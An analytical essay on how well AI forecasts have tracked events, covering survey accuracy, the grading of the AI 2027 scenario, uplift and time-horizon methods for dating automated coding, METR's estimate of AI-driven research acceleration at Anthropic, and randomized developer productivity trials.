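SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which participants forecast too high a score. Some argued that AI companies worked especially hard on it, and that scores usually rise quickly to near the maximum once they start climbing. Epoch AI finds these arguments sensible and isn't sure why the score stopped at 81%. The forecast for Cybench was too low, partly because many participants thought companies would avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny.

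The largest error was underestimating revenue. The survey's outdated starting figure explains only part of this error. Actual revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling would have brought it to only $19 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. The participants were more optimistic about AI than nearly anyone, yet they expected about half the revenue that the companies were soon making. They also expected the public to care about AI much more than it did.

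The survey included questions about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Participants gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Another question was whether the persuasion rating would rise, but OpenAI dropped that category in April, so that question went unresolved.

The benchmark forecasts were close, but their accuracy didn't show whose date for human-level AI was better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that a naive reading of the results puts the world roughly on track for human-level AI in 2030, the group's median, though participants who expected it later than 2030 were just as accurate. A year of benchmark scores therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for distinguishing between people who disagreed by decades about the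 transition.

AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January, but its questions run to the end of December, so it has no results yet. Other forecasts about 2026 have partial results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the companies passed $100 billion by July. In August 2025 Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the same panel expected. The score reached 94% by September 2026. Forecasts also depend heavily on who is surveyed, since AI Digest's readers had forecast 40% by the end of 2025.

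The choice of which forecasts to check also matters. *2025 in AI predictions* collects notable public predictions about 2025 and finds that most expected too much of AI. Its author points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. A survey avoids this bias because people who expect very little to happen answer the same questions as everyone else.

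### Did the endpoint move?

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. The panel has also dated milestones too late. Near the end of 2025, its median expert expected the best AI model to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the improvement was smaller than it looked, because 33% was five problems out of fifteen and four earlier models had solved three between them. The score still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

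In April and May 2026 the institute repeated a question from the panel's first survey, about how much AI will matter by 2040. Panellists answer on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average answers of people who took both surveys:

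| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

After nine months in which AI had beaten many forecasts, the experts moved up by a fifth of a level on average and the superforecasters by two-fifths. Some participants changed more, with 15% going up by more than a level and 11% going down by more than a level.

This is the panel's only before-and-after measurement of the endpoint. The panel was also asked when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that beats nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen, the experts' answers imply that this agreement becomes more likely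 than not only in the late 2050s. The panel hadn't been asked this before, so the answers can't show whether the expected date has changed. They are also partly forecasts of other people's opinions, and such forecasts are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out an error in its treatment of an earlier question of this kind.

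Individual forecasters have changed their dates more, though not always in the direction one would expect. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks people who have published dates for AGI. In 2025, the year of the Olympiad gold, Todd was the only one who moved to an earlier date. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date made it earlier.

The panel may have shifted only a little because its members are slow to learn from their mistakes, like the political experts in Tetlock's study. Or they may never have thought a medal or a coding score was good evidence about how much AI would change society, and so had little reason to change their minds when it came early.

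The second explanation is possible even when an event is very surprising. Superforecasters gave Olympiad gold only a 2.3% chance, which left room for a very large update, but they had no reason to make one unless they thought its likelihood ratio was well above 1. There is good evidence that many forecasters don't see AI capabilities that way. Neither side in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration expected to learn much from many of the capabilities. Epoch AI gives the example of the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. He disagrees with forecasters who expect it sooner largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it.

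This defence works less well for mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem, in 2050. That was three years after their date for machines that can do every task better than people. When they named jobs that would be among the last for machines to take over, computing and mathematics was the most common category. Todd reports that by December 2024, in a newer survey of over 1,000 researchers, the date for a famous problem was later, at about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts were more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a prize problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled another in November.

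Different researchers dated different tasks, so these dates don't prove that any one researcher thought solving a famous problem would require human-level AI. But as a group they put it among the tasks they expected to take longest, and one of those tasks has now been done at least 24 years earlier than they forecast. They can reasonably respond that mathematics turned out to be easier for machines than they had thought, as people eventually concluded about chess. They would then need to say which of the other tasks they dated latest might turn out to be easier too. The panel's answers don't yet show how forecasters have responded, because the latest answers to the question about 2040 came months before either result.

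Some of the panel's other answers are hard to explain unless its members failed to update. In the same survey, they forecast METR's time horizon for software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, slightly more than double in eight months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert's date for eight hours was 2030. The experts seem to have expected the trend to slow sharply just after the period they were forecasting most carefully. Doubts about whether benchmarks matter to the economy can't explain the later date, because both questions were about the same benchmark. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model with a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

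So the small change on the 2040 scale may be reasonable for someone who never put much weight on benchmarks, but it was still a mistake to repeatedly expect progress on them to slow down. Anyone who bases their date for AGI on a general sense of how fast AI improves has learned that they underestimate that speed, whether or not the Olympiad itself matters.

The clearest way to separate the two explanations would be to ask people beforehand how much a milestone would change their forecast, but hardly any of these surveys did. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a small attempt with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and what would happen to society, if AI systems achieved certain results in tests of their ability to do AI research. If AI systems achieve those results,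 METR can ask the same eighteen people again and see whether they revise their forecasts as they said they would.

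## Scenarios checked against events: AI 2027 and its successors

The surveys asked about milestones one at a time. A scenario puts milestones in order and dates each one, so readers can check the pace of events across the whole sequence. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a scenario for the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with mid-2025, then scrapped the completed draft and started over. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later because they also gave some probability to much later dates.

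In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project explains how it uses the scenario. It writes a detailed trajectory, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following that trajectory. If so, the project estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and shifts the remaining dates to match.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an early check by an outsider, judged that by the end of September 2025 events had caught up with the scenario's predictions for August. Five months of the scenario had therefore taken six, a pace of about 83%. The scenario's rapid climb to superintelligence starts around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At the 83% pace, those 21 months would take 25, so the climb would start in May 2027.

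This assumes that the pace of the early part of the scenario will hold for the rest. That is a large assumption, because AI does little of the research early on and nearly all of it later.

### The ladder to superintelligence

In the scenario, the leading AI company automates coding early in 2027. This speeds up its research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again, and by the end of the year the company has superintelligence. The forecasters have since changed some of the names and definitions, and they now use four main milestones:

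- *Automated Coder*: the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher*: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- *Superintelligence*.

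Nobody has reached any of these, so the gradings cover only developments that come earlier in the scenario, such as benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and AI's help to researchers. Someone who expects AI to automate coding and then get stuck on the rest of research could have predicted much the same for 2025 and 2026. The AI Futures Project guessed in February 2026 that even by the end of the year it would be hard to say with confidence whether the climb would begin in 2027.

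### About 65% of the predicted pace

The February grading put progress on the scenario's numerical predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the comparisons were:

| | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, starting from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18bn | about $20bn |
| A leading AI company worth $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
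| Leading company's head start on its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise to superintelligence would begin around the end of 2027 and end in mid-2029. The forecasters also expected growth in companies' computing power and staff to slow, which moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% depends heavily on the method of averaging. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The mean of all fifteen is 75% and the median is 84%. The AI Futures Project instead grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. It reasoned, sensibly, that the forecasters are mainly unsure how capable AI will be for a given amount of computing power, so they learn little about when the milestones will arrive from seven correct predictions about computing power. Depending on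 the method, the climb would begin anywhere from May 2027 (at 84%) to April 2028 (at 58%).

The result also depends on which version of a prediction one checks. A graph of coding ability that the project shared contained an error. Actual progress was 66% as fast as on that graph, but 104% as fast as in a typical run of the underlying model in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027.

*Uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a group's work, also scored low. By early 2026 the forecasters thought they had overestimated how high uplift was when they published the scenario. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their old one for the scenario's start. The low score therefore mostly reflects the correction to their starting estimate, and is weak evidence of how fast uplift was growing.

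*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. Events may well have sped up, but the set of predictions had also changed. The update dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one with the poor result on SWE-bench, and some predictions about computing power. The worst remaining error was about how much the public would care about AI. One of the forecasters later suggested that they should perhaps have left this prediction out, because public awareness doesn't make AI progress faster or slower. That is a good argument, but it would have been more convincing before they knew the result.

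### How long a task must an Automated Coder manage?

The forecasters first relied on METR's time horizon to turn AI progress into a date for the Automated Coder. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how each system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve falls to 50%, and its 80% horizon is shorter. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so the system itself may need only minutes for a two-hour task.

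METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the updated 2026 version of the measure shows growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made forecasts for 2026. A month later, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative.

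The trend is useful, but nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He also estimated that horizons were doubling every four months. A threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, so on a simple exponential trend it would bring the milestone about six months closer without any change in METR's measurements. Lifland and colleagues say it isn't clear that any finite horizon would be enough. They also found strong disagreement about how much the trend would speed up as AI improved, which can change the date enormously.

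A system's horizon also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about twenty times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon may be only a half or a third as long as on METR's. A factor of twenty is 4.3 doublings, or seventeen months of progress if horizons double every four months.

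Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they grow.

### Extrapolating uplift

Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other methods in August. Their favourite uses coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track the amount above 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. Their simplest version needs three numbers, and Kokotajlo's best guesses were:

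- AI currently speeds up coding at the leading companies by a factor of 2.
- The quantity (uplift − 1) doubles every five months.
- An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

So (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. At 3.5 months per doubling, it takes about 15 months, and the Automated Coder arrives in November 2027.

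Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Doublings | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 4.95 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 2.66 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 6.57 | May 2029 |

The target makes little difference here, though it causes a lot of trouble with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the forecasters' full model, adds about four months. The present uplift matters much more, but nobody has measured it well.

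The 4 in the table is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The 1.2 is the top of the range that Kokotajlo took from trials with software developers, though METR (2026) thinks that selection effects make those trials very weak evidence about how much AI's help has grown. Kwa (2026) instead uses the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. The most doubtful is probably that each line is as useful as before, since AI can make code longer without making it better.

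The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Average reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so (uplift − 1) grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Part of this growth came from a model that was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, and correcting for that gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would affect the doubling time less than the level of uplift. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

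### Extrapolating revenue

The other new method uses revenue. The forecasters found that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first got an Automated Coder.

Revenue avoids some of the doubts about benchmarks and surveys, because companies report it and customers who pay for AI presumably find it useful. But the required level of revenue is again a guess. Kokotajlo and the others expected revenue to grow roughly five- to sevenfold a year. If it grows sixfold, a company reaches ten times its present revenue in about 15 months and a hundred times in about 31. Revenue can also rise without bringing an Automated Coder closer, if a company charges more or uses more of its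 computers to serve customers.

Kokotajlo's three methods gave very similar dates, and overall he gave an even chance of an Automated Coder by November 2027. Using the same methods, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead gave January 2030 and January 2029, respectively.

### An outside estimate from inside Anthropic

Until November 2026, most evidence of how much AI speeds up research at a leading company came from the company's own reports. METR tried to provide better evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and looked at internal data on staff, computing power and unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

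METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
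| Range from different ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| What METR would not be surprised by | 1.3 to 3 |

METR guessed that AI assistance caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a larger part when it began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

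Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR states that the redactions removed a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redacted parts include the reasons for the 80% figure, the one most relevant to whether AI is speeding up its own development. Cotra works at METR but didn't see the full report.

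### From behind the scenario to ahead of it

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that METR's estimate put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. It took the estimate to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's main estimate to 1 gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

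The change from 70–90% of the scenario's pace in August to five months ahead of it in November comes mostly from measuring something different. The August figure averaged many kinds of prediction, while the November figure covers only the speed-up due to AI, which had scored badly in February. The forecasters chose this measure because it drives the rest of their scenario, but events can be ahead on it and behind on others.

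An overall speedup of 1.7 is ahead of the scenario's uplift of 1.9 for the end of 2026 because the 1.9 applied only to software research. Progress also comes from more computing power, so speeding up software research speeds up overall progress by less. If software improvements accounted for half of progress, an uplift of 1.9 would make overall progress 1.45 times as fast, and an overall speedup of 1.7 would require software to improve 2.4 times as fast.

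The forecasters had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November a chance of under 4%. In August, Kokotajlo had given a Superhuman AI Researcher even odds of arriving before 2029. Now all the update's authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

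| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

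Cotra explains why doubling overall progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. To double overall progress, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about METR's estimate. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of each, that speedup takes four to nine times as much labour. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, the figure today might be around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

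This is hard to reconcile with the August forecast, which started from a coding uplift of 2. Going from 2 to 10 in three months would mean that (uplift − 1) had doubled every month, and coding uplift should be higher than uplift across all research work. So either the August estimate was probably far too low, or the November calculation is too high. If 10 is right, uplift is little more than one doubling away from the level that Kokotajlo associated with an Automated Coder. The disagreement is about the present, so better measurement could resolve it before any milestone is reached.

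### Other readings of the speed-up

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun by a pseudonymous blogger in 2024, offers a rival explanation for Anthropic's change of pace. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same a year later. OpenAI's speed-up came from a new method, large-scale training to reason through problems step by step, at a time when AI coding agents weren't good enough to have helped much. If AI were speeding up its own development, one might expect the industry's best models to have sped up twice, to four times the original rate. But each company seems to have sped up only once, so Anthropic may have benefited from the same method later.

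Other evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI and might have caught up. METR's estimate also drops to 1.4 when it includes every developer. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

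But late adoption of a training method doesn't explain why METR's team, who had seen the hidden evidence and knew that other causes were important in late 2025, thought AI was now the main cause. If Anthropic got a single boost from reasoning training, its scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate, then eventually slow down as the gains from the method run out. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the line should get steeper. Another year of scores from Anthropic and its rivals would help a great deal in distinguishing the two explanations.

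A single jump is also possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could support a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same rate before and after. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much harder, because they continue along the steeper line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fits well. There are too few models to tell this apart from a steady increase to 1.9 times the old rate.

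How much METR's report should change a reader's estimate also depends on what that estimate was before. Suppose someone gave a speed-up of 1.7 or more a 4% chance, as the forecasters' model did, and thinks METR was eight times as likely to report one if it was real than if it was not. Their probability rises to 25%. If they had started at 20%, it would rise to 67%. The eight is invented, and anyone who trusts METR's reading of the hidden evidence might choose a larger number. The forecasters' full model skips this step and assumes METR's estimate is right, because it keeps only the runs that match it. Mowshowitz was less surprised because Anthropic had already suggested a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and wonders why others needed METR to tell them. Even so, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50% and worries that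 some people are overreacting.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A doubling without extra computing power is evidence against economists who thought that bottlenecks would limit progress almost immediately. Experiments could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson always found more plausible. Davidson also notes that sceptics who deny AI's role still have to explain the faster progress. If research labour didn't increase much, each unit of research must be producing more than they thought, which also makes a later explosion somewhat more likely.

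### Forecasters who grade themselves

The forecasters chose which predictions to grade and how to average the results, and they made many of the estimates themselves, including those for uplift. So far there is little sign that they have skewed the grading in their own favor. In February they preferred the lowest of the available averages and publicized their own graphing error. But they could still share blind spots, and the same few people decide when a prediction is too old to count. The grading would be more convincing if an outsider did it, using a fixed list of predictions and an averaging method chosen in advance.

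Their forecast dates moved later during 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The dates moved earlier again in August, and the biggest change came in November. Critics could take these shifts as evidence that the forecasts follow the latest news.

A good forecaster may change direction, because one who could predict the next revision should already have made it. The size of the revisions is more informative. For a consistent forecaster, the squares of all the changes in a probability should add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. If the starting probability is 50%, this limit is 0.25. Going from 50% to 20% and back adds 0.18 to the total and leaves the forecaster as uncertain as before. One such swing could be bad luck, but a forecaster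 who keeps making them is probably overreacting. The project publishes its forecasts as full distributions, so someone could apply this test to them after a few more updates.

The agreement between methods deserves more suspicion. In August Kokotajlo was struck that three methods had "independently" given basically the same answer, and became somewhat more confident. The methods do use different data, but Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland used the same methods and reached an overall date more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, so Kokotajlo's own judgement probably explains much of the agreement.

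In November the methods also used data from the same company. METR's estimate, the staff reports and the figures on automated research all come from Anthropic, and most depend on the same recent models. The second and third results therefore add much less evidence than the first, as with two benchmarks that test the same skill. If Anthropic's progress in 2026 turns out to have been a one-off catch-up, nearly every date in the table will be too early.

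### A scorecard with reversible verdicts

Another dated forecast has had a different kind of grading. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A scorecard posted two years later gave each of eight predictions a verdict instead of estimating an overall pace:

| Verdict | Predictions |
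|---|---|
| On track | AI outpaces college graduates across knowledge work; effective computing power keeps growing; investment soars towards a trillion dollars |
| Wrong | Freely available models fall far behind those of the leading American companies |
| Open | AI does an AI researcher's job by 2027; the US government starts its own AGI project by 2027–28 |
| Too early to grade | An intelligence explosion in 2027–29; superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s |

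Grading predictions this way can't produce a new date, as measuring the pace of progress can. Three predictions on track and one wrong don't average to anything useful, especially since the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade but not always the most important. It is better at showing which part of an argument has failed. Aschenbrenner wanted strict secrecy partly because secret methods would give America a lasting lead, and that argument is weaker, whatever the timetable, if a rival can download a similar model a few months later.

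Most usefully, it states what would change each verdict. For example, the verdict on freely available models returns to "open" if those models fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row. The AI Futures Project showed in August and November how new evidence had changed its dates. In February it listed the numbers it would watch, but it didn't say beforehand how much a given number would change its forecast.

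Such rules don't remove every dispute. A commenter argued that the prediction about freely available models was a miss but not a clear one, because these models are still far behind the best ones and investors clearly expect proprietary models to keep an advantage. The scorecard's author kept the verdict, reasoning that models three to six months behind the best, at much lower prices, are the opposite of fading away, but conceded that the margin wasn't huge. The author also agreed that whether the leading companies have a lasting advantage is a separate question, which a reader could reasonably consider open. The 18-month rule specified a result that would change the verdict.

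## Controlled trials and graded work: whether test scores carry over

Forecasters rely on benchmark scores because new scores come out every few weeks and are easy to compare. But a score works as a milestone only if systems that do well on the test also do well at real work. Researchers have checked this by having people do their usual jobs with and without AI, and by giving AI whole pieces of work and asking whether an employer or client would accept the result.

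### Sixteen developers, with and without AI

At the start of 2025, the best model could fix 55% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which come from popular open-source software projects. Maintainers of such projects might reasonably have expected AI to help them a lot. METR tested this in a randomized trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

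METR recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects were large (1.1 million lines of code on average) with strict standards. The trial went as follows:

1. Each developer listed real work they wanted to do, such as bugs to fix, in pieces of up to about two hours.
2. They forecast how long each piece would take with AI and without it.
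3. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for that piece. If they could, they were free to choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.
4. They did the work while recording their screens, made any changes that a reviewer asked for, and reported how long it had all taken.

It matters that the developers listed the work before the coin flip. Earlier workplace studies found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

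Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Nobody had expected this:

| | Change in time with AI | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

After finishing, the developers still thought AI had saved them time, even though they had reported the measured times themselves. Each did only about 15 tasks, so they would have had trouble seeing the pattern.

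Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing clear on the other ten. Many of the five were specific to this setting, so they warned readers not to conclude that AI was useless elsewhere.

An older trial shows how much the setting can matter. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports on programmers who had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those who used GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, took 56% less time. Copilot's model was far weaker than the ones METR's developers used, so the quality of the AI can't explain why it helped so much more. The programmers were different from METR's, and other studies have found that AI helps less experienced workers most. But the task was also extremely favourable to AI. Becker and colleagues point out that it was very basic,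 that the programmers could see its automatic tests, and that the model's training data probably included many similar servers.

### Nobody wants to be in the control group

METR's follow-up trial, which used newer tools, suggested instead that developers worked about 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it. In *Beyond benchmarks*, an article based on an interview with Ajeya Cotra, Mogensen and Stockton caution that problems with the trial's method limit confidence in this result.

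The main problem is which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. By then many developers disliked working without AI. Some wouldn't join a trial that might require it, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted AI's help. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. With AI, five take half an hour each and the other five still take two hours. AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 12.5, so the developer works 1.6 times as fast. If the developer submits only one of the tasks that AI speeds up, along with the five that it doesn't, the trial will show a speed-up of 1.14 times.

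So the true speed-up was probably larger than METR measured, but nobody can say by how much. The bias gets worse as AI improves, because the people it helps most become the least willing to give it up. A trial that compares AI with no AI will therefore become less reliable just as AI approaches a milestone based on that trial. Cotra would like AI companies to run randomized trials when they roll out internal tools. If a company gave half its staff a new model a month early, nobody would have to work without AI, though the trial would measure only the improvement over the previous model.

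### Why staff report larger gains

Surveys at AI companies give much higher speed-ups than METR's trials. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of a factor of 4, which forecasters have used to help estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. Some of the difference may be real, since the surveys cover different people, who use newer models and have few limits on how much they use them.

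People may also misjudge how long work with AI takes, because they can easily imagine the typing it saved them but may forget the minutes they spent explaining the task, waiting and correcting mistakes. In METR's first trial, developers thought they had worked at 1.25 times their normal speed, but the true figure was 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their figure of 4 would really be about 2.7. That is still far above METR's range, so this mistake probably isn't the whole explanation.

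Surveys and trials also measure different things. A researcher might spend 35 hours of a 40-hour week working as before, and the other five getting AI to build charts and run extra checks that would have taken 85 hours by hand. The researcher has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40 and can honestly report a speed-up of 3. But without AI, the researcher would never have made most of those charts. If the charts and checks were only as useful as ten hours of ordinary work, the week was worth 45 hours, a speed-up of about 1.1.

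METR's first trial has the opposite fault. The developers had to list their tasks beforehand, so the trial mostly left out work that people would do only because AI makes it quick, and some of that work is valuable. Anyone who bases a milestone on a survey should therefore ask how long the staff would need, without AI, to produce something equally *valuable*.

### Experts' work in GDPval

For GDPval, OpenAI picked 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP, and experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager has to prepare a price quote for medical equipment. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%.

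Epoch AI, which had seen little sign of an economic effect to match benchmark scores, compared benchmarks to searching under a streetlight. Researchers need tests they can run quickly and often, so they choose clean tasks with definite endings. This is a fair description of most benchmarks, but it doesn't quite fit GDPval, because OpenAI paid people to judge the results.

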